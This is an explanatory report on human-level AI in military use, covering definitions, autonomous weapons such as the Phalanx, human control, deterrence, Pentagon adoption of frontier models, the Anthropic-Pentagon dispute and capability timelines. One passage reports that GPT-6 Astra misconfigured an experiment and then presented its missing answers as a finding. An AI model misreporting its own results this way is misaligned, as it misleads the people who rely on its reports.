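# Human-level AI in military systems: arms control, deterrence and strategic stability

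## What is human-level AI, and how would it differ from today's autonomous weapons?

Human-level AI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. "General" distinguishes it from software that does only one thing, however well, such as playing chess or recognising a ship. Armed forces have for decades used weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, but none of these weapons is close to human-level AI. More recently, armed forces have also adopted general-purpose AI models for intelligence work and planning. These models have so far stayed mostly separate from autonomous weapons, and much of the debate about AI and war concerns what would happen if the two were combined.

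Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but American government documents now use the word much more broadly. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order gives the new term the old term's legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. This definition would probably include the computer that aims a ship's gun.

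### Where the threshold lies

Definitions of AGI set very different thresholds. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to set up a Pentagon steering committee on AGI, defines it as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and contrasts these with narrow systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains. The words "potential" and "most" leave room for dispute. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are plainly not narrow. One official could argue that those of late 2026 already qualify because they have the potential, while another could argue that they do not qualify until they have shown that performance on more than half of cognitive tasks. The bill includes no test or list of tasks, and it does not specify whether the human benchmark is an average person or an expert.

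Congress passed a revised version in December 2025 as part of the yearly defence law. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) kept the term "artificial general intelligence" but dropped the definition. It lists systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" among systems more advanced than any in existence, so legislators evidently thought of it as still to come.

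The political scientist James Fearon sets a much lower bar for AGI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he defines it as any present or future computing capability that handles tasks which until recently only people could do, or which people cannot do at all. The frontier models of 2025 meet that definition, and so would a superintelligence. Fearon made it broad on purpose. He argues that AI will not undo the main effects of nuclear weapons, and he wanted to answer everyone who claims the opposite, whether they have current models or imagined superhuman ones in mind. The drawback is that such a broad definition sets no threshold for judging when something new has begun.

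Karl Mueller of RAND, the American research organisation that published the collection, uses a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must perform a broad range of complex, important tasks better or more efficiently than people, and it must also be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own. A model that drafted war plans better than any general staff but needed engineers to train its successor would not qualify. AGI in this sense does not yet exist, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. He includes self-improvement because enthusiasts base their predictions of explosive economic growth and transformed armed forces on it.

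Some of the disagreement about AGI and war therefore comes from differing definitions. A writer who includes self-improvement in the definition has already assumed the cause of sudden change. For weapons, a definition close to the Senate's is more useful, provided that it refers to what a system can actually do. A system that could run a naval operation as well as a competent officer would raise most of the hard questions about command and error, even if it could not redesign itself.

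### A gun that selects its own targets

Intelligence is different from autonomy. A landmine is fully autonomous, because nobody decides anything when it goes off, but it has no intelligence. Zachary Kallenborn, in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, gives the example of a sheet-iron mine that Confederate forces laid in the American Civil War. He writes that such a weapon needs only a sensor, a way to process what the sensor picks up, and a way to set off the charge. The US military also classifies its weapons by what the human operator does, and hardly at all by how sophisticated the machine is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A narrow autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself within one fixed kind of task.

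The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is a clear example of today's autonomous weapons. It entered service on American warships in 1980 as a last resort against missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defences. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file describes a fully automatic sequence in which the gun detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a threat, then assesses whether it has destroyed it. People are left out of this sequence because they react too slowly. By Kallenborn's figures, a person needs about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, while one German-made defensive system can react to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond.

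People decide almost everything before the Phalanx fires. Its designers chose the types of target, mainly fast objects in the air, with helicopters and speedboats added in a later version. The gun can reach only about a mile around the ship, and it operates automatically only while the crew have that mode switched on. US policy requires similar limits for autonomous weapons in general. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area that fit its commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator.

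Other narrow weapons operate within looser limits. Israel's Harpy, which its maker describes as fully autonomous, is a loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives at the source. The Congressional Research Service names Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers. A Harpy covers far more ground than a Phalanx, and its operators know less about what it will encounter there, but it still responds to one kind of signal in one way.

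### One order, three uses

Suppose a hostile coastal state has threatened shipping, and a government orders its navy to "keep this strait open for a week". A frigate's Phalanx gun helps by firing at missiles that come within reach, but it can't carry out the rest of the order. Someone has to interpret the aim, including whom the strait must be open to and whether it counts as open if ships may pass but no insurer will cover them. Someone has to break the aim into smaller ones, such as clearing mines, escorting tankers and making the stock of interceptor missiles last seven days. When the enemy tries something new, someone has to invent a response, perhaps a decoy convoy or a change of route at night. Someone also has to negotiate with tanker captains, the port authority and the officer in charge of the other side's patrol boats, who may accept a quiet arrangement that spares both fleets.

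Unlike a narrow weapon, which makes none of these choices, a human-level system could make all of them. How many it would make in practice depends on where its owners put it.

In **on-board use**, the system runs inside a single weapon, such as an uncrewed patrol boat whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Suppose a fishing boat drifts towards a tanker. A narrow weapon would compare the boat with a stored target profile and fire or hold fire. A human-level system could hail the crew in their own language, notice that their nets are dry, move between the two vessels, or fire a warning shot. It would also have to judge whether sinking the boat would serve its orders, since killing fishermen might widen the conflict and close the strait for a month. One boat's fuel and ammunition limit the harm from a bad judgement, but the harm could be much greater if every boat in the flotilla runs the same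 software and makes the same mistake.

In **directing use**, one system commands many weapons, for instance two hundred drones, the patrol boats and a missile battery on shore. This resembles what armed forces call mission command, in which orders state a purpose and leave the method to the subordinate, except that the subordinate is a machine. On the second day it might calculate that destroying the coastal state's missile launchers at once would make the remaining days much safer. That step follows from the order, but it could start a war that nobody in the government wanted. Congress told its new steering committee to study this relationship between commander and machine, including how commanders keep oversight of mission command and how people can override an AI.

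In **advising use**, the system plans and people act. The admiral's staff describe the situation, the system returns several plans with estimates of losses, and the admiral picks one and gives the orders. People order every shot, but the system chooses which options to present and may also have assembled the admiral's picture of the strait. With an hour to decide, the admiral may be unable to check either.

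Frontier models have already entered military work by this last route. Anthropic has stated that US defence agencies use its model Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), updated in April, repeats that statement and adds that there is no public evidence of Claude or any other frontier model in an American autonomous weapon.

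### Human control

Human control is a person's real ability to understand, approve, alter or stop a use of force. The usual shorthand describes the person's place relative to the "loop" of finding and firing at a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets, but an operator watches and can halt the attack. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention.

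The same gun can allow different degrees of control. RTX, the manufacturer of the Phalanx, says on its page *Last line of defense* that control stations on the Block 1B version let operators view and identify a target before the gun engages. The US Department of Defense's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not prescribe any one arrangement. A commander can meet the requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates on its own.

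All these terms concern the moment of attack. They suit the Phalanx, because little else remains to be decided by then, but they fit the strait example poorly. There, an officer could approve every target individually and still have no control over the plan that put those targets on the list. Activation also differs between the two cases. Switching on the Phalanx determines nearly everything it will do, whereas giving an AI the order about the strait leaves most decisions still to be made.

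### Deterrence and stability between states

Arms control means agreed limits on making, holding or using weapons. The Ottawa Convention, for example, bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. Limits generally need verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Verification is easier when outsiders can tell a weapon from a civilian product. States that cannot agree on limits sometimes settle for confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting the weapons themselves.

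Deterrence is dissuading an attack by making it look unlikely to succeed or too harmful to the attacker. A defender can harden, hide or duplicate potential targets so that an attack looks futile, which strategists call denial. A defender can also threaten to retaliate, which they call punishment. Mueller stresses that either method depends on what the attacker's leaders believe, so a mistaken belief about a rival's new technology can matter as much as the technology itself.

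A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could then retaliate. These are typically missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, because an enemy struggles to find them all at once. A disarming first strike aims to destroy or disable all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Fearon illustrates the value of a second-strike force with North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy. Before the nuclear age, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States.

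Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or rush to build up its forces. While each side trusts that its own weapons would survive a first strike, neither gains much by firing early. A side that loses that trust may build more missiles or put them on higher alert, and in a crisis it may be tempted to fire while it still can. Its rival can see this and has reason to be alarmed too. Strategists call a strike preemptive if the attacker believes an attack is already coming, and preventive if it is launched earlier to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous.

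Narrow weapons can also disturb this balance. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, notes in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that nobody has called for a ban on automated ship defences, but that very effective defences against ballistic missiles could undermine nuclear deterrence. General systems could disturb the balance in further ways because they have properties that the Phalanx, an automated ship defence, lacks.

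The same AI product can serve both civilians and soldiers. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that in August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to an AI portal that already offered Gemini. The public uses all three. Software is also easy to copy, although Fearon cautions that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm must go through factories and many small decisions before any force can use it.

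Predictability is the hardest of these properties to manage. Commanders want to know what their own weapon will do, which is easier if it follows clear rules. But in combat against other machines, an opponent can learn and exploit those rules, so a weapon that improvises has an advantage. The Future of Life Institute expects this conflict between predictability and improvisation to grow as the technology improves. Testing also becomes harder. US policy calls for new tests whenever a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, and testers have no complete list of behaviours to check if a system can devise new methods in the field.

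| Property | Narrow autonomous weapon | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | One task, such as shooting down missiles near a ship | Any order that a capable officer could carry out, including the one about the strait |
| Transfer between civilian and military work | Slight; a Phalanx has no civilian job | A model that schedules a shipping firm's tankers could also plan a convoy |
| Copying at little cost | Each copy is another gun; South Korea paid about $13.7 million apiece for nine | Each copy needs only computing power to run, though drones and missiles still need factories |
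| Behaviour that nobody can list in advance | Designers can write down the targets and the response to them | Testers can only sample, because the system may devise methods that its makers never considered |

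## How far have armed forces already adopted general-purpose AI?

Armed forces now use general-purpose AI for office work, intelligence analysis and planning, and the United States has put frontier models into a system that helps find targets. In nearly every documented case, people use the model for advice and take any action themselves. Most of the evidence is American, because a lawsuit, a records request and a government audit have revealed details that other states do not publish.

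### From research projects to purchases

A decade ago, armed forces had little visible part in building general-purpose AI. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute searched journals, conference proceedings, online lists and the web for every active project on artificial general intelligence. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Few had military connections, and most of those that did were American university groups with military funding.

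Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the earlier survey with a wider search that included company databases and code repositories. They counted 72 active projects, nine of them with identifiable military connections. These nine mostly did basic research, with a few tactical applications, and they found no major military effort to build artificial general intelligence for strategic advantage. The wider search also raised the count for 2017 from 45 to 70, so the field had grown much less than the rise from 45 to 72 suggests.

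Both surveys relied on published information, and the second searched mainly in English, so they could easily have missed a secret programme. Their standard for general AI was also low, since a system qualified if it could reason across many domains, even poorly. More importantly for this question, they counted the organisations building general AI, whereas armed forces have mostly bought it. Fitzgerald and colleagues expected governments to matter mainly as regulators of private projects. Two of the four largest projects on their list were OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, and OpenAI and Google now both supply the Pentagon.

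In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI throughout its work by 2025. It called for trained staff, shared data and modern computing, which an organisation needs whether it builds its own models or buys them.

### Maven and the classified networks

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017. According to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, the project began in partnership with Google and used image-recognition software, a form of narrow AI, to pick out and classify targets in large volumes of battlefield data. The data company Palantir later took over the project, and its Maven Smart System has become a central part of NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme.

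American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude was also in use during at least one military operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned its use there. The court could not tell what the executive's concern had been, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

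Other models have since replaced Claude in Maven. Michael said in September 2026 that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was defending a switch he had helped bring about, and he gave no error rates for any of the models.

Maven is the closest documented link between frontier models and weapons. An error in a targeting system can contribute to a strike on the wrong building, even if an officer gives the order. Pentagon strategy documents leave decisions to military leaders and authorised personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It lists intelligence analysis, planning support and predictive maintenance among current uses. Offensive cyber operations may be an exception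 to this advisory role, because a model with access to software tools can carry out a series of steps without waiting for a person each time. Anthropic's terms allowed such operations, but that does not show that anyone used Claude for them.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal has far more users than Maven but is much further from combat. It opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. It can hold sensitive but not classified information. Vincent reported that the Pentagon wants staff to use its version of ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents, including travel forms.

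Michael has said that the portal grew from 80,000 users in December to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. That would be more than two-fifths of the department's workforce, although the figure doesn't show how many rely on the portal and how many tried it once. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI could draft a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000.

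Users describe a more limited tool than these figures suggest. One official told Vincent in September that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes with it achieved as much as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this official could not connect the models to other software, give them access to an email inbox, or build agents, which are models that carry out several steps on their own. A chatbot with these limits cannot send an email or direct a drone. Access may vary, since the portal's staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July.

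### A request for models that rarely refuse

Commercial models refuse some requests, which can hinder legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. Military users are likely to have this problem more often because they routinely ask about weapons and attacks.

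The Pentagon wanted OpenAI to supply a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the phrase in an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. But OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract does not contain it.

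The records establish that the Pentagon asked for a low refusal rate, but the evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI agreed to it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had agreed, a low refusal rate would not be permission to put the model in a weapon. But it would remove an obstacle that stops requests immediately, whereas a contract term has no effect until somebody enforces it.

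### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see what the military asked the model to do. The Pentagon accepted the terms for more than a year. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

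The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memo's line that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" as a sign of the department's priorities. Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

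The Pentagon made a serious argument about who should decide in wartime. Elected officials and the law already limit what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits gains some say over operations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, had expected the department to call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception. No commander under attack could work that way. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic answered that it was describing the weaknesses of its own product, not second-guessing commanders, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

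On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

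Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that it had to challenge Hegseth in two courts because he had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled it unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

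The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that Claude remained unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to fear that Claude might fail the military during operations, given the limits built into the model and the contract terms still in dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

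Both rulings were still in effect in late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models by September 10, and Michael expected to finish that month. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Changing suppliers ended the argument over Anthropic's terms, but the judges' worry about unpredictability applies equally to ChatGPT and Grok. The change also weakened one barrier to using frontier models in weapons. If suppliers must accept any lawful use, the main limits are the law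 and the Pentagon's own policy, which a later secretary can rewrite.

### Preparing for human-level AI

The U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for more capable AI systems in section 1535 of the defence law for fiscal 2026. It assigned the work to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to artificial general intelligence, study whether rivals are pursuing it, and write a strategy for adopting it. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on December 31, 2027.

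The committee's members are some of the busiest people in the department, and Congress gave them no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues warn that they may hand the work to subordinates and settle for a report that merely meets the deadline. The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, but as of June 30 no public document showed whether it had. Congress did not require an announcement, so the lack of one does not prove neglect.

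The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a separate effort with a more immediate purpose. Hegseth proposed it on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command's planners want to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7 and begin operations by October 1, 2027. Their stated mission is to field cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, which narrow AI can support. The new command needs legislation, although the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

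There is no documented link between the command and the steering committee. Congress created the committee nine months before Hegseth announced the command, and the command's planners report directly to him. The two could still affect each other, because a drone headquarters would be an obvious place to try using one AI system to control many weapons.

The Pentagon has few staff overseeing the AI it already has. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August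 2025. Officials said other priorities had intervened, including guidance on generative AI, so some of the effort went into related work.

Congress has also asked for a standard way of assessing AI models, but the Pentagon has until June 2027 to design it and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year do not count as major. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may be available only to a small group, and that it is unclear how the Pentagon would assess them.

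### China, Israel and Ukraine

China's government has openly pursued military AI for years, and in 2020 it made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, part of its plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, so a company there would find it harder to sustain a dispute like Anthropic's. Evidence of what Chinese forces use is much weaker. The Belfer Center cites researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. This shows that Chinese researchers are exploring such models for training and planning, but it doesn't show that military headquarters rely on them.

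There is better evidence that Israel and Ukraine have used AI in combat, but less that the AI was general-purpose. Israel has used Lavender and Gospel to help select targets from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Ukraine used Palantir software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped it strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson. These systems are more like the original Project Maven than a frontier model that can take on unfamiliar tasks. Smaller states could quickly acquire general-purpose AI by licensing commercial models, now that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their earlier bans on military use.

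## When could human-level AI be built into weapons?

Human-level AI could be advising commanders within a few years, but building it into a small weapon would probably take longer. Four things have to happen before an armed drone can use it. First, AI has to become able to do mental work as well as a capable person. Second, the model has to be small enough for the drone to carry, or the drone needs a data link that survives jamming. Third, the AI has to see and move well enough to act in the physical world. Finally, an armed force has to test the weapon, approve it and produce it in useful numbers.

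An AI needs only human-level mental ability to advise commanders. If an admiral's staff want plans for keeping a strait open, the model can run in a distant data centre while people watch the strait and fire the weapons. Approval for advisory use can be quick. In 2026 the Pentagon took only about half a year to move most of its classified work from Claude to other models, and a better model could replace those just as quickly.

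Running the model on board a weapon requires all four conditions. Using it to direct drones requires fewer, because the model can stay at headquarters while the drones steer themselves with narrow software. The model still needs working links to the drones, and someone has to approve giving it command.

### Forecasts of human-level mental work

Miles Brundage gives the earliest date. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He took no position on robotics and allowed that a serious effort to prevent this outcome could succeed.

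Two other chapters give later dates. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who write about arms control, use the working assumption that AI will first match people at most economically valuable work in the early to mid-2030s, but their argument does not depend much on this. Mueller, whose definition also requires the AI to improve itself, did not expect it before the 2030s. He thought armed forces would then need more than a few years to integrate it widely.

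The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. In April and May, the panel forecast when a commercial system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

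Those dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Under the same assumption, the experts' median answers gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent removes the assumption and gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050. By this calculation, the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s, some thirty years after Brundage's date.

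Most of this gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and different definitions explain little of it. Brundage's milestone is about as demanding as the panel's, since both cover nearly all valuable non-physical work. His is stricter on cost, because he expects computers to be cheaper than people, whereas the panel's system could cost five times as much. The panel's milestone includes work away from a computer, such as persuading someone in person. It also counts as reached only when most panellists agree that it has been, which could add a delay. But neither difference plausibly accounts for decades. Mueller's definition is stricter than Vaynman and Volpe's, yet his date is about the same.

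Definitions matter more for judging how close today's models are to human level. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI, by the standard of matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He excluded physical work and dealings with other people, which together make up much of an officer's job.

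The forecasters' short-term record gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. The panel also predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Brundage erred in the other direction by expecting AI to be superhuman at almost all of mathematics and coding by the end of 2025, whereas the most striking results in mathematics came in 2026.

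### Measured progress on mental work

The Remote Labor Index, introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), is one of the better measures of whether AI can do whole jobs. AI agents receive real freelance projects, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a data analysis, with the client's brief and files. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The best agent at launch matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

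A crude extrapolation from these figures gives a date close to Brundage's. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in a little over a year, from one success for every 39 failures (2.5 percent) to about seven for every ten (41.3 percent). If the odds kept rising at that pace, the success rate would reach about 95 percent around the end of 2027.

That calculation is doubtful because it extends a straight line through only two data points, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. Some of the earlier gain also came from better tools around the models, including a second AI agent that criticises the first one's work and sends it back for revision. Freelance projects also start with a clear brief, whereas a naval staff often has to work out what the government wants.

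Leading AI models still fall short of human level on ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave them its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them as it would grade employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. All of their results would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted them.

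OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A military planning system that made the same mistake could report that the sea was empty when its reconnaissance drones had run out of fuel. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six of the newest models and found that none of them yet met the standard for an employee.

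Models well below that standard can still give useful advice, since an officer can correct a flawed plan. So the Pentagon's present use of these models does not show that they already match its officers.

### Fitting the model into a weapon

To illustrate the size problem, suppose that a human-level model has a trillion parameters, the values a model learns in training, and that engineers store each one in 4 bits, or half a byte. The model then takes up 500 gigabytes. A compact computer on a drone might have 64 gigabytes of memory, so the model is about eight times too big. Halving its size three times would reduce it to 62.5 gigabytes.

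At that size the model only just fits, because the remaining 1.5 gigabytes would have to hold the camera software and the working memory the model needs while reasoning. A designer would probably want a fourth halving or a larger computer.

The date depends on how quickly engineers can make a small model do what only a large one could do before. Nobody can measure that rate for human-level AI until there is a human-level model to shrink. Three halvings would take a year and a half if the necessary size halved every six months, or six years if it halved every two years. Each doubling of on-board memory would reduce the number of halvings needed by one.

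A smaller model might also lose reliability in ways that its average score would not show. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI explain in *AI and International Security* (2026) that a model can do many tasks it would fail if it answered quickly, provided it has enough computing power to reason for longer. A drone might have room for the model but lack the computing power to let it reason at length.

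Speed is a problem even when the model runs in a data centre. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on one set of tests and more than four minutes to begin its answer. In four minutes, a speedboat at 40 knots covers more than two and a half nautical miles. The test problems were hard, and Anthropic sells a version of the model that is two and a half times as fast at twice the price. But if the whole wait before the answer begins shrank in proportion, it would still last more than a minute and a half.

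On a drone, memory speed sets a tighter limit. Suppose the on-board computer can read 200 gigabytes per second. With the simplest model design, it must read all the model's parameters to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. If the parameters take up 62.5 gigabytes, each token would take about a third of a second, and a 300-token paragraph about a minute and a half. A design that used only a tenth of its parameters for each token could finish the paragraph in nine or ten seconds. That is fast enough to decide whether to hail a fishing boat but far too slow to stop a missile. Any practical weapon would use narrow software for split-second reactions and the general model for slower decisions.

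The computer also needs power. If it drew 60 watts on a small drone whose motors drew 300, the drone's flight time would fall from 30 minutes to 25. A commander might accept that for a scout drone that has to make difficult judgements, but not for a cheap drone that only has to hit a tank.

These limits matter much less on larger platforms. An uncrewed patrol boat has room for a full server and an engine to power it, so it could carry the 500-gigabyte model without shrinking it. The first weapon with human-level AI on board is therefore more likely to be a boat, a large aircraft or a ground vehicle than a small drone.

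A data link avoids the problem of size but makes the weapon depend on communications. An enemy can jam radio, and a transmitter can give away its position. A drone that trails an optical fibre is immune to radio jamming, but it can fly only as far as the fibre reaches. A human-level system that only directs drones is easier to protect because it doesn't have to control every movement. It could give two hundred drones their orders before launch and revise them whenever a link works. While the link is down, each drone would rely on its narrow software, without human-level judgement.

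### Seeing and moving

Frontier models are much better at mathematics than at interpreting pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models, including smaller and faster versions. The best five models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when questions were scored in groups of four closely related ones, and a model passed a group only if it answered every question correctly on all four tries.

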